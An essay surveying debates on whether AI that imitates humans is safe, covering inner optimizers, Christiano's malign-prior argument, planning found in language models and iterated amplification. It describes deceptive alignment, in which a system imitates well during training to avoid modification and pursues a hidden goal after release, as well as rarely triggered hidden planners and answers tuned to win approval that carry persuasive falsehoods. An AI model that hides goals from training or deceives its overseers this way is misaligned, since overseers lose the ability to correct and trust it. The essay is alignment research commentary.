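Both sides agree that people plan, and that a good copy of a person has to reproduce the results of that planning. Suppose the lead scientist in the Parkinson's example recommends testing compound B first, because it is cheap and its failure would also rule out compound C. An imitator that gets such recommendations right for new compounds must weigh costs and consequences in much the same way. Michael Cohen went further in 2019, writing that an imitator of humans should contain a weak, conservative and lazy optimizer because humans are optimizers of that kind.

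*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on how it works internally, and nobody can tell from its behaviour alone.

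Planning inside an imitator is harmless as long as it uses the goals and options of the scientist being imitated and affects nothing except the prediction. It becomes dangerous if its conclusions reach the outside world and the planner either has a different goal or plans far more thoroughly than the scientist.

The planner could also be more capable than the person it models. Yudkowsky argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting someone can take more intelligence than being that person. If a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors, the writer only had to multiply the primes, but a program predicting the page has to factor the number. Someone asked for random words can easily say "mongo", but assigning that word a 20% probability in advance would require knowing the speaker extremely well. Yudkowsky compared such a predictor to an actress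 who portrays a character's mistakes without being prone to them herself.

Commenters objected that being human also involves tasks nobody does perfectly, so whether predicting a human is harder than being one depends on the level of performance required. Several accepted the narrower claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a system passes the human level. This affects how dangerous an inner optimizer could be, but it is no reason to think the optimizer's goals would differ from the person's, since an actress can know her character's weaknesses and still wish the character well.

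### Choosing what to think about

Yudkowsky's oldest argument comes from *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), which responds to people who wanted to build an AI that only answers questions. They thought it would need no goals. Yudkowsky replied that it "needs goals in order to decide how to think", since it has to choose what to learn and which methods to try. Cohen and Hutter restate this as an argument about imitators:

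1. Imitating a person means predicting what the person would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is an accurate prediction.
4. Most goals are best achieved by first taking control of humanity and using all available resources.
5. The part of the system that directs attention will recognize this and act on it.

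The original post was about a superintelligence that also rewrites its own code. Yudkowsky said that building a safe one was a big and difficult problem, but he did not say it was impossible.

Cohen and Hutter reject steps 4 and 5. They argue that "most" in step 4 is too loose, because it fits long-term goals best and a prediction is due almost immediately. Their main objection, to step 5, concerns what the attention-directing part would believe about its own choices. Suppose the imitator is predicting a manager's reply to a complaint, and this part can direct attention to the customer's tone or to the invoice. Either choice changes some numbers in the computer's memory, and then the computation ends with a prediction. Such choices have never had any other visible effect.

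To plan to take over the world, the part of the system that directs attention would need a model in which its choices of what to think about affect something outside the computer. That model is more complicated, because it has to describe a connection the system has never observed. By Occam's razor, which favours simpler explanations, this part should model its choices as affecting only the computation.

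Cohen and Hutter argue that even if a good predictor of people already understands the world, including the computers in it, it would need something more to plan. A description of the world covers only what its computers actually do, but to compare options, a planner also has to represent what would happen if a computer did something else. They concede that a computation can affect its surroundings through flaws in the hardware. But engineers work hard to prevent such effects, so one is unlikely to happen by accident, and a planner that has never seen one has no reason to look for one.

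This reply works best when the system learns from fixed records, because its predictions then never change what it sees next. If developers deploy the system and train it on the results, the data will show its outputs affecting customers, which the more complicated model can help explain. Occam's razor also makes the dangerous belief improbable without ruling it out, and a predictor trained on thousands of articles about how AI systems work already has much of the information needed to form that belief.

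In January 2023, Yudkowsky also argued that a system able to simulate a human's means-end reasoning must have that ability somewhere inside it. In Cohen and Hutter's version of the argument, this planner then discovers that controlling people is the best way to achieve its ends, so it controls them. Cohen and Hutter accept that the ability is there but dispute the conclusion. One of their objections is that human planning is somewhat lazy, and predicting it doesn't require planning that uses every available resource.

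A planner needs a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects, and returns only a plan. Suppose the imitator simulates someone planning to manufacture computers by sending emails and making bank transfers. The planner returns a list of keystrokes, but no computers get made unless something presses the keys. The calculation itself would be dangerous only if the planner were working out which values to write into the memory of the computer it runs on to change the world, and simulating a person never requires that.

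If operators connect the imitator to a keyboard, its outputs become keystrokes, but they carry out the plan the person would have followed. The network still has a general ability to plan, however, and later training with rewards could direct that ability toward other goals. Cohen and Hutter themselves consider long-term planning agents dangerous.

### Whether unlimited planning is easier to learn

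In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019), David Krueger raised the possibility that an imitator learns to plan but gets the details wrong. The post has three steps:

1. A flexible model that prefers simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should come close to the process that produces them, which involves planning.
2. It should not be expected to learn exactly the right process.
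3. It might therefore plan towards goals that people don't share, and would then probably seek things like resources and self-preservation.

Krueger gave the example of an AI that learns to plan from a person who plans only so far ahead, or whose wants can be satisfied, but doesn't learn those limits. In the Parkinson's example, the scientist plans for the next five years and goes home in the evening. A copy without these limits is an open-ended maximizer again. Krueger was very unsure how much this mattered, and noted that an approximate copy might be good enough, or that developers could restrict the model so that it doesn't learn to plan.

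Cohen and Hutter state a stronger version of the worry and reject it. In this version, "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator will at some point find that optimal planning is the simplest description of what people did. It will then plan optimally in similar situations, which typically means taking control of humanity first. Cohen and Hutter object that nobody has ever taken over the world just to make sure of finishing a task, so no record of human behaviour fits that description. They add that even people who agonize for hours over the wording of a paper are easy to distinguish from an optimal planner. If a few records did fit, it would be cumbersome to suppose that people plan optimally in those situations and like humans in all the others.

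Some invented numbers show how the evidence could outweigh simplicity. Suppose that leaving out the limits makes the description of the scientist 40 bits shorter, so a predictor starts with odds of about a trillion to one in favour of the unlimited planner. Each day the scientist goes home at six, which the unlimited planner would do only one day in 16, so each day's record counts 4 bits against it. After ten days the two descriptions are equally likely, and after twenty the odds favour the correct one by about a trillion to one.

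Records help tell the two planners apart only where they would act differently. The scientist's working hours distinguish them, but a paragraph about which compound to test may not. The 2024 paper by Cohen, Bengio and colleagues relied on the same limitation. It considered a description that matches the person until some new event occurs and then departs from them.

Cohen had already made a similar objection to Krueger in 2019, arguing that a predictor would immediately discard the hypothesis of a dangerously powerful planner, because people are never seen taking over the world. Krueger called this "a very good argument" but thought it described an ideal statistical predictor better than a neural network. Krueger thought networks often learn in bursts, finding a general explanation first and the exceptions later. A network might therefore learn to plan before learning that people plan within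 limits and by rules of thumb. It would be dangerous in the time between, as in the first ten days of the example.

The risk during that window depends on what the network is connected to. If it is training on recorded answers, it only outputs probabilities for the training program to compare with the records, and nobody carries out its plans. The window is dangerous if developers release a partly trained network, or if the planner can somehow prevent later training from changing it.

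### Imitating now in order to act later

Hubinger and colleagues describe how a planner might prevent those lessons from changing it. In their example, a robot runs five times on a grid of nine squares. The training objective is to reach corner A, but the robot's own goal is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. The training program can modify the robot only after each of the first two runs. If the robot goes to B in the first run, the program changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, the program does not change its goal, and it can reach B in the other three. A robot that understands the situation will therefore go to A until training ends.

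They call this deceptive alignment and give three conditions for it:

1. The system has a goal that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.
2. It has some idea that training selects for a particular objective, and of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to end.

The argument, applied to an imitator, is that an inner optimizer could predict what the person would do, output exactly that throughout training, and pursue its own goal after release. During training it would score as well as an honest imitator, and a discriminator that sees only outputs could not tell the two apart.

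Cohen and Hutter point out that the robot learns by reinforcement, so the example doesn't show that this could happen to an imitator. They also dispute the assumption that an inner optimizer would naturally come to believe that it lives in a program on Earth, that training may change it, and that it will later be released. It needs to understand only the current computation to be useful for prediction. It doesn't need to assume that anything continues after the next adjustment, or even to have a view about which part of the world it is.

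Hubinger and colleagues wrote that it is unclear when training would encourage a goal that extends across changes to the parameters. They thought this most plausible for tasks in which actions in one run have lasting effects on later runs. Predicting recorded answers is not such a task. They also suggested that a system could learn about its training from its data. For example, a program that forecasts the prices of technology shares might learn about it from news about AI. That could meet the second condition, but it wouldn't give the system a goal that concerns what happens after training.

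Cohen and Hutter also dispute the claim that good imitation would protect the inner optimizer from change. For the deception to work, some part of the network must correctly predict the person. During training, the inner optimizer's only useful function is to approve that part's output, and as they put it, "a rock could do that". Its parameters would be more useful for something else, such as detecting cases that the imitating part gets wrong, so training should gradually repurpose them. They compare this to a network that has learned to identify the subjects of pictures and the artists in recordings. If it is then trained only on pictures, it will gradually get worse at identifying artists.

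They say this argument is not conclusive, partly because a network may use the same parameters for several purposes. This matters because a good imitator needs some ability to plan, and training will preserve that ability regardless of whose goals it serves. Only the unwanted goal is superfluous, and it might take up very few parameters. It would take experiments to find out how fast training would remove that goal.

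### Characters and simulated civilizations

In 2022 the writer Gwern Branwen described an imitator of human text that comes to treat its own recent output as the beginning of a story about a superintelligent AI. It then continues the story the way it predicts such stories go, with the AI taking over the world. Branwen considered this plausible but not likely. Cohen and Hutter think it is unlikely unless someone sets it up deliberately, since "people on Earth wrote this" is a better explanation of the data. Also, a human author can describe a takeover without knowing how to carry one out, so an imitation of the author won't produce a plan that works. This reply is persuasive about total control, but it doesn't cover lesser crimes, because plenty of authors could write a convincing fraudulent email for their villain.

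A much stranger argument, from Christiano's 2016 post *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, concerns the kind of ideal predictor that Cohen and colleagues studied in 2024, which gives more weight to models with shorter programs.

1. Some very short programs simulate an entire universe with simple laws, in which intelligent beings eventually evolve.
2. Some of these beings work out that another world may be using programs like theirs to make predictions, and want to influence that world.
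3. They arrange for their universe's output to match data that such a predictor might see, such as records of what a person did.
4. At an important moment, they output something that serves their own interests.
5. If the predictor has given their program enough weight, it makes the prediction they want.

A program this elaborate can compete because the straightforward explanation of the data is also long. It has to specify the laws of physics and the exact place in the universe where the data comes from. Beings who want influence would concentrate on places where someone is about to make an important decision, which narrows the search. Christiano thought such programs might start with more than a billionth, or even a millionth, of the total weight, which he called "an absurdly high number". *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, a later restatement, adds that the program must also specify how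 to read an output from the simulated universe, for example from one cell of a grid at regular intervals. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* applies the worry to imitation, using the example of a predictor that must guess what a person will write after thinking for a year in a sealed room.

Cohen and Hutter accept that the hypothesis of such beings is coherent but deny that a predictor would give it much weight. To choose their targets, the beings have to draw from some distribution over important worlds. A program could draw from that distribution directly, without the beings. If describing the beings and their scheme takes 20 extra bits, their program gets only about a millionth as much weight as the direct one. Like the direct program, the beings have to guess where in the chosen world the data comes from, so they gain no advantage there.

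The dispute depends on whether a program can describe "important worlds" more briefly than it can describe a universe whose inhabitants work out what is important. Christiano thought it couldn't, because specifying the predictor's method takes more code than specifying the simplest universes that support life. Cohen objected in 2021 that the inhabitants could not know which part of their universe the predictor reads. Christiano replied that they could try many possibilities at once. They could also make the attempt with a probability of 1%, which would reduce their program's weight by only 7 bits.

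*Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* (2025), written by a former sceptic, concludes that the argument is not obviously flawed. The ideal predictor doesn't expect to be part of the world it predicts, so data from a robot on an inhabited planet, rather than, say, the inside of a star, is surprising. Beings who care only about decision-makers would make such data less surprising. But their universe would have to be simple, produce life fairly early and contain enormous computing power, and they would have to care a great deal about other universes. The author guessed that the predictor is probably safe in practice.

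The argument is weaker still for real imitators, because no network has the computing power to simulate a universe. A commenter on the 2025 post suggested limiting the predictor to programs that finish within a set time, and another pointed out that this would usually exclude even a full simulation of our own universe. The second commenter still worried that the search might find a compact predictor with goals of its own, which would predict accurately until a false prediction was useful to it. This worry does not involve distant civilizations and is close to the one Hubinger and colleagues raised.

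### How accurate the imitator has to be

Cohen and Hutter's positive argument is that a system which caused human extinction would be a very poor imitator. This argument doesn't require a nearly perfect copy, because it still holds if the imitator makes ordinary errors. An imitator that picks the wrong compound 10% of the time still behaves like a scientist. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps that no human would take, and the imitator makes each mistake independently once in a thousand times. The chance that it makes all ten is one in 10³⁰.

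The calculation changes if the mistakes have a common cause. Suppose that once in a billion decisions, something activates a hidden planner that takes all ten steps. Retrodiction would barely penalize such a rare flaw, but a system that makes 100 billion decisions would activate the planner about a hundred times.

The positive argument therefore depends more on errors being unrelated than on their being rare. An inner optimizer would make them related, so the safety claim depends on the rebuttals as well as on the simple observation about poor imitations. Cohen and Hutter's demand for rigour from their opponents is fair, and several of the opposing arguments don't meet it. But developers who want to rely on an imitator need evidence that it contains no inner optimizer, and showing that the arguments for one are weak doesn't provide that evidence.

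### Planning found in trained language models

Researchers can now look for planning inside language models, which are first trained to predict text. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Representations of "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different second line, ending in "a powerful habit". They could also make it end the line with an unrelated word, such as "green".

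Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, point out that this evidence came from a few examples in one closed model. They tested 23 open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. For each pair of rhymes, they calculated the difference in a model's average internal activity between lines with one rhyme and lines with the other, then added it at a single point near the end of the first line. This changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. One of Google's Gemma models had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing", and after the change it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

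*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) sets a stricter test. A representation counts as a plan only if it causes the model both to output a particular later word and to choose earlier words that fit it. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the next word is "accountant". Of the five Qwen models examined in detail, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an", while the two smallest always chose "a".

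Switching off the features for the planned word made successful models less likely to choose "an", and making those features five times stronger helped models that had failed. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but seldom planned far ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) also found that results depended on model size. In larger models, a simple probe could often read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, an average of eight tokens in advance. But a probe can detect information that a model never uses, so this is weaker evidence of planning than an experiment that changes the output.

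Most of this evidence concerns plans to use a certain word within the next line. In a pure predictor, a representation of "accountant" may just be a good guess about what the human writer has in mind. The model can use that guess to predict "an" without preferring that "accountant" appear. The model came closer to pursuing a goal when it switched from "rabbit" to "habit" in the couplet, since it found another way to complete the rhyme. But these studies don't show a model searching through alternatives and scoring them by an explicit objective, as the definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires. None of them found a goal about anything beyond the text.

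The results support Yudkowsky's premise that good prediction involves choices made with a later result in view. Planning increased with model size, so the lack of longer plans in 14-billion-parameter models is only weak evidence that much larger models lack them.

Claude 3.5 Haiku and the Qwen models in the main experiments had further training to make them useful assistants, so they are not pure predictors. Maar and colleagues tested nearly every model both before and after such training. The versions with further training rhymed better, but both versions showed signs of planning, so short-range planning doesn't depend on rewards.

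Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, compared two versions of a small Gemma model on programming problems, one trained only to predict text and one fully trained. They selected 60 problems that the fully trained version could solve and could classify its method on 24. It solved 13 by planning and 11 by improvising, which meant choosing each token without preparing for a later one. The version trained only to predict text solved all 11 of the problems the fully trained version had improvised on, but only 7 of the 13 it had solved by planning.

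On one problem that the prediction-only version failed, it had competing plans for the correct formula and a wrong one. When Nainani and colleagues suppressed the wrong plan, this version produced the correct formula. They concluded that the further training had improved planning that was already there. They found no planning when the fully trained version completed the couplet about the carrot. This seems to conflict with the finding by Maar and colleagues that even models with a billion parameters plan their rhymes. The results may differ because Nainani and colleagues looked for a plan to use one specific word, while Maar and colleagues changed a whole family of rhymes.

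If further training can select among a predictor's existing plans, it might select ones that earn reward in ways the person would never have chosen. Today's leading models were trained with rewards, so finding unwanted goals in them would not by itself refute Cohen and Hutter. A fair test of their claim would have to look for such goals in the same models before reward training.

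## Human imitation as the distillation step in amplification

Christiano also hoped to use bootstrapping to make an imitator better than the person it copies. In bootstrapping, a system copies a person who has AI assistants from earlier rounds of the same training. In an Arbital post on apprenticeship learning, Christiano wrote that this process could in principle go well past human level. A good demonstration would also show people clearly how a human can control something far more capable than themselves, though Christiano thought it would probably work only in a very carefully chosen domain.

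### The training loop

The general scheme became known as iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. With imitation as the training method, it goes like this:

1. Train a system, A₀, to copy a human who works alone for a fixed time, such as an hour.
2. Give the human a harder task and many copies of A₀. The human splits the task into parts, sends them to the copies and combines the answers. This is amplification.
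3. Train a new system, A₁, to produce in one quick step the answer that the human and the assistants reached together. This is distillation.
4. Replace A₀ with A₁ and return to step 2.

A₀ has no knowledge beyond its human's, so it helps only because it is fast and the human can use many copies at once. The rounds needn't be separate, since developers can train the assistant continuously and always give the human the latest version.

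AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that became superhuman without training on human games, learned in a similar way. Its neural network suggested moves, a search program used those suggestions to look ahead and find better ones, and training then taught the network to predict the search program's choice directly. In IDA, the human with assistants replaces the search program. But unlike a game of Go, a research plan has no winner or score, so the only standard for a good answer is the human's judgment about how to split up questions and combine the results.

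Christiano described the ideal end point of this process in January 2016 and called it HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". In HCH, a person named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as he would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Nobody can build such a machine. A comment on Christiano's post defines HCH as the limit of a series of learned predictors, each trained on the one before, and notes that reaching the limit would take infinitely many training runs. In a variant called strong HCH, the copies can also write to each other directly and share a memory.

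ALBA, from February 2016, was Christiano's first full training procedure of this kind, and it didn't use imitation for distillation. A human rates actions, and an agent learns to take whichever action would get the best immediate rating. The human and several copies of that agent then form a slower but better judge, who rates the next agent. Evan Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls the version that distills by imitation "imitative amplification". It repeatedly trains a model M to imitate Amp(M), which is a human answering questions with access to M. Hubinger's full proposal also has Amp(M) inspect M whenever the training target changes.

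### One question in two rounds

Suppose the lead scientist in the Parkinson's example must decide which of twelve compounds to test first. In an hour, the scientist can read up on one compound or glance at all twelve. A₀ copies this hour of work, so its answer is a hurried guess.

In the first round, the scientist asks twelve copies of A₀ to assess one compound each. Each copy returns the report the scientist would have written after an hour. The scientist spends an hour comparing the reports and recommends compound B. This recommendation reflects 13 hours of human-quality work, although the scientist spent only one. After training on many questions answered this way, A₁ can immediately produce answers that match 13 hours of such work.

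In the second round, the scientist again asks for twelve assessments, this time from A₁. An assessment of compound B now resembles the work of a scientist who sent one assistant to study its toxicity, another to study whether it reaches the brain, and ten more to study other matters. Suppose the assessment reveals that B breaks down in the liver, which no one could have discovered in an hour. The scientist then recommends compound F instead. The answer reflects 12 × 13 + 1 = 157 hours of work, and A₂ learns to give answers of that quality.

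After ten rounds, the figure would be about 68 billion hours, or 7.7 million years. Consulting that many people, or that many copies of A₀, would be absurd. With distillation, the scientist never makes more than twelve calls per question.

The example assumes that the work divides neatly and that the new system learns everything the group knows, but neither assumption has to hold exactly. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018), Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei point out that the collaboration can be very inefficient as long as it helps at all. If ten assistants together do only 10% better than one, the next system still has something to learn. The process would stop if there were a kind of question on which the group did no better than a single assistant.

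### Copying the answer or seeking approval

Let Y be a question and M₂ the human with assistants. Distillation by imitation trains the new system to output what M₂ would answer to Y. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, describes the alternative as a search through a set D of possible answers for

X* = the X in D that maximizes M₂("How good is answer X to Y?").

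Suppose M₂ would write a recommendation that it rates 8 out of 10. Among a million other possible texts, one contains a better argument and would get a 9. Another contains a subtle falsehood, phrased persuasively enough to get a 9.5. A system that imitates M₂ writes the recommendation rated 8. A system that searches for the highest rating writes the text with the falsehood, even though M₂ would never have written it.

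Hubinger has argued that imitation is safer than training for approval because of what each would produce if training worked perfectly. Imitation would lead to HCH, a tree of people. Training for approval would lead to a tree in which people alternate with systems that say whatever rates best, so flattery and trickery can enter at every level. One reply is that the people in HCH could also search for whatever rates best, by asking their copies to rate one text after another and keeping the one rated highest. They would need instructions not to do this, and those instructions might leave the group unable to solve some problems.

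Christiano leaned towards using both imitation and reward. The 2018 experiments used imitation, but Christiano and colleagues suspected that many important applications would need a reward learned from the human and assistants. Imitation alone has the same problem here as with the robot that couldn't stack blocks as fast as the human, because the new system has to do in one step what a group did in many, and may be unable to match parts of the group's answers. Copying first gives the system reasonable answers to improve, and it can then use a reward to learn which of its own possible answers are good.

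The combination gives up the safety argument for the copycat, so its safety depends on whether the amplified human can tell when the best-rated answers are misleading. Christiano hoped it could, because the amplified human has many assistants, each nearly as capable as the system being trained. A human judging alone would fall further behind that system in every round.

### Imitations of imitations

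Yudkowsky set out a long list of objections in 2018 in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, which includes Christiano's replies. He was especially interested in the idea that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person is as trustworthy as the person, whereas a system trained to win that person's approval is not. Because real imitations are inexact, he called an imitation with a degree of imperfection D a D-imitation, and a system that imitates a group of D-imitations, with further imperfections of its own, a DD-imitation. This raises the question of how quickly trustworthiness disappears as D grows.

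Yudkowsky thought the safety of an imperfect copy of a human depended on the kind of imperfection. In his view, a copy that behaved exactly like Christiano but was five IQ points less intelligent would be nearly as safe as the original. But he saw no guarantee against harms that people can't detect if all we know is that people can't tell the copy from a human.

Yudkowsky illustrated such a harm with a program that solves Rubik's Cubes. Developers can easily test whether it solves them, but not whether it also manipulates the computer's memory chips so that they transmit mobile phone signals. Training for a testable behavior, X, therefore doesn't produce a system that does only X. An exact copy of an honest programmer would avoid the problem, because the programmer wouldn't add a transmitter.

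Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would solve this problem but considered it implausible, and said the scheme did not rely on it. Two other things were supposed to do the job:

- An overseer smarter than the system, with some access to its internal workings, checks whether an action has hidden purposes. Christiano called this informed oversight.
- Other techniques look for situations in which the system would behave very badly, or for evidence that there are none.

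Christiano thought both were hard, and wrote that a proof that either was impossible would largely persuade him that the approach was doomed. This is a considerable retreat from the 2015 copycat, which was appealing because nobody had to recognize dangerous actions. In amplification, imitation makes each step more modest, and oversight has to catch its mistakes.

Small errors can also build up over rounds. Suppose each new system, starting with A₀, fails to reproduce its overseer's answer 1% of the time, and any such failure makes the answer wrong. The damage depends on how many earlier answers each new answer needs:

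| Round | Needs 1 earlier answer | Needs 2 | Needs 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% correct | 97% correct | 88% correct |
| 2 | 97% | 93% | 21% |
| 3 | 96% | 86% | almost 0% |

The exponents are the same as the hours in the scientist example. The answer in round two contains 157 pieces of work, and the chance that all of them are right is 0.99¹⁵⁷, or 21%. If each answer uses only two earlier ones, accuracy still falls to 28% by round six.

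The human can reduce the damage by checking answers. In the two-answer case, suppose the human sends each subquestion to three assistants and accepts the majority's answer. If their errors are independent, the final error rate settles at about 1.1% however many rounds follow. But three copies of one system will tend to make the same mistake, so asking the question in three different ways would help more than repeating it.

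This calculation treats all errors alike. Christiano hoped that imperfect imitations would "mess up all over the place" without beginning to optimize for anything harmful, so they would be less intelligent than the human but no less trustworthy. On that view, accumulated errors produce a useless system, which the developers can notice. A hidden goal that survives each round of copying would be much worse, because the answers might remain excellent and the developers might not notice it.

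### How much checking a bad predictor needs

One of Christiano's earlier suggestions was to train a very large collection of predictors, in the hope that at least one honestly tried to predict the human. Operators would look for questions on which the predictors disagreed, ask the real human, and discard the predictors that did badly.

Yudkowsky estimated how long this might take. In his example, the group of imitated humans exchanges a quadrillion messages to answer a question, and corrupting any one of a billion chosen messages would be enough for an attack. A dishonest predictor can have a chance of corrupting each of those messages by taking only a millionth of the probability away from honest predictions. Each comparison with the real human then lowers the predictor's relative weight by about one part in a million. A million comparisons reduce it by a factor of *e* (about 2.7), and seven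 million by a factor of about a thousand.

Some members of a large dishonest group would also get lucky, so Yudkowsky doubled the figure to 14 million comparisons. Each would take a person a day of thought, or about 38,000 years in total. He suspected that the operators might need that much work for every bad predictor.

Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the number of comparisons per bad predictor could stay constant as the problem grows. He called the mathematics tricky but not frightening. But by then he had become pessimistic about large collections of predictors for other reasons, and preferred to verify systems and examine their internal workings.

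Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed how much slower such a system could be than an unsafe rival. Yudkowsky would have been interested in a scheme that was 20 times slower if it solved the other problems. Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal to the approach, because developers wouldn't use it. A collection of a million predictors far exceeds both limits.

### Whether good parts make a good whole

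Yudkowsky also objected that even perfect imitations of kind people might not make the whole system kind if each person in the tree works for a day and sees only a small part of the problem. He called this arrangement a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", after John Searle's thought experiment in which a person who knows no Chinese follows rules for answering Chinese messages. Even if the room as a whole understands Chinese, the person inside can't use it to order a dish they like. Similarly, kind people carrying out a computer program's steps can't make the program kind if none of them knows what it does.

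Yudkowsky wanted to know how such a group could invent Hessian-free optimization, a way of training neural networks that uses information about the curvature of the error. The members begin with arithmetic and can learn algebra by the end of the day, when their time is up, but none ever understands calculus. Yudkowsky could see how they might invent the method by blindly running a program for a smarter mind, but then that mind's values would be the ones that mattered.

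Christiano replied that the plan was to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimization, combine them in ways that add ability without adding such optimization, and repeat. He said the argument had never been that a system with well-meaning parts must mean well. He agreed that trustworthy agents could still carry out an untrustworthy search together, in which case "we're back to square one". The disagreement was about how far people can divide intellectual work into pieces that each worker understands, and Christiano proposed to settle it by finding simple tasks on which the two sides' intuitions differed and testing them.

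The compounds are an easy case, since the scientist can understand a report about liver metabolism without having done the research. Yudkowsky's case is harder because the person who combines the answers must use an idea that takes more than a day to learn. Longer shifts would help, but they would make each training example take longer to collect. Yudkowsky accepted that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano could do good things, but objected that the actual plan allowed only a day per worker.

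*Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* objected that ALBA could match a rival system only in abilities that come from learning with feedback, not in those that come from search, logic or a close resemblance to the human brain. It also argued that ALBA rested on plausible claims that would be hard to prove, because nobody has a good formal model of a human with limited time to think. Christiano answered that learning was the main source of power in current AI and the hardest to make safe. He expected no formal proof, and aimed for an argument from plausible assumptions with very good evidence for each.

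### Whether "aligned" keeps its meaning

Armstrong raised a problem with passing alignment from a weak agent to a stronger one. Suppose a human trains an agent with a reward that matches human happiness in all ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones the human thinks to test. That agent trains a more capable agent to pursue the same reward, and so on, with each agent passing the reward on faithfully. Eventually one is powerful enough to take over, and it pushes the world into circumstances where the reward no longer matches human happiness.

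No agent changed its goal, so there was no single step at which alignment failed. The first agent would have done the same with the same power, and it was called "aligned" only because it was weak. Armstrong concluded that it makes little sense to speak of an agent that is aligned at one level of capacity and stays aligned at the next.

Christiano replied by defining an aligned agent as one that tries its best to do what its human wants. By this definition, an agent that could see that the next agent's reward would lead it to take control away from people, and passed the reward on anyway, was not trying to help. A person can sincerely try to help an alien without knowing everything the alien values, and Christiano thought trying in this way would be enough to avoid catastrophe.

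Armstrong asked whether working out what people really want in every strange situation was any easier than giving the first AI the right goal. Christiano gave an ordinary supervised learner as an example of a system that tries to help. Such a learner does roughly what its trainer wants on familiar inputs, but it may generalize catastrophically to unfamiliar ones. Armstrong said this possible failure probably summarized the whole objection. Christiano considered it part of the separate problem of making machine learning reliable, which would arise even if the reward were correct.

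Christiano's definition answers Armstrong's example, in which the agents pursue a fixed reward regardless of what the human would think of the outcome. The definition is harder to apply to a trained imitator, because developers can observe that A₁ gave the same answers as a helpful person but not whether it was trying to help. A₂ will also face questions that nobody asked A₁.

### The 2018 experiments

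Christiano and colleagues tested a version of the loop at OpenAI on five artificial tasks with known answers. In one, the system has to follow a permutation of 64 items. This is like having 64 numbered lockers that each contain a locker number, with no number repeated. The system has to work out which locker someone reaches by starting at locker *x* and following the numbers for *k* steps, where *k* can be as high as 63.

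To find the locker 13 steps from *x*, the overseer asks the learner which locker is six steps from *x*. Suppose the answer is locker 40. The overseer then asks which locker is six steps from locker 40, and takes the last step without error by looking inside the locker the learner names.

The overseer was a short program written for each task, not a person. Four processes ran at the same time:

1. The overseer program answered some questions with the learner's help, and the researchers recorded every subquestion it asked and every answer it gave.
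2. A neural network learned to predict the overseer's decisions.
3. That network took the overseer's place and answered many more questions, again with the learner's help.
4. The learner trained on those questions and answers.

The method used imitation to copy both how the overseer divides up questions and the finished answers. At first the learner answered at random. It learned walks of two and three steps first, because the overseer could work those out alone by opening lockers. Once the learner had copied those answers, the overseer could handle longer walks. The tasks began with eight items and grew towards 64 as the learner's accuracy passed 85%.

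For comparison, the researchers trained an identical network directly on correct answers. Amplification solved all five tasks with at worst a modest slowdown in training steps, and needed about twice as much computation per question. Direct training took tens of millions of correct examples. Amplification needed far fewer calls to the overseer program:

| Task | Calls to the overseer |
|---|---|
| Follow a permutation | 7,000 |
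| Evaluate a variable defined through other variables | 6,000 |
| Find the label shared by a group of connected points | 20,000 |
| Find the shortest path through a network | 24,000 |
| Add up a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

Reducing the overseer's work is important because in real use the overseer would be a person. Learning how to split a walk in half is much easier than learning where every walk leads.

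The learner was always somewhat less accurate than the overseer it assisted, and the overseer was slightly less accurate on long walks than the learner was on the shorter walks they depended on. The table of compounding errors shows the same pattern, but here the losses didn't ruin the result, because the learner kept training on short and long walks together and its early mistakes shrank. Assuming a fixed loss per round is therefore too pessimistic for tasks like these. The researchers also stabilized training by having the overseer consult an average of the learner's recent versions.

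These results show that a learner can improve by training toward a target that depends on the learner itself, without an outside score. Christiano and colleagues said the results don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks, or whether a network could learn how people do it. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) described the work as very early and limited to "simple toy algorithmic domains". The experiments used no learned rewards, and the researchers could choose a set of practice questions that already covered every subquestion.

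The experiments also didn't test safety. The question of where a walk through the lockers ends has a factual answer, and the learner had no opportunity to give an answer that was accurate but served another purpose. The method was meant for questions like which of two public transport systems a city should build. Waiting to see which was better would take a decade, and human judges may be far from the best answer. An overseer could ask about routes, costs, delays and disruption, but would then have to decide how much a shorter wait for some passengers is worth to everyone else. Christiano and colleagues hoped the learner would pick up such value judgments along with the skill. Ought, a nonprofit, set out to gather evidence on whether people with assistants can solve hard problems this way, which the experiments had left out.

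### A snapshot of a person

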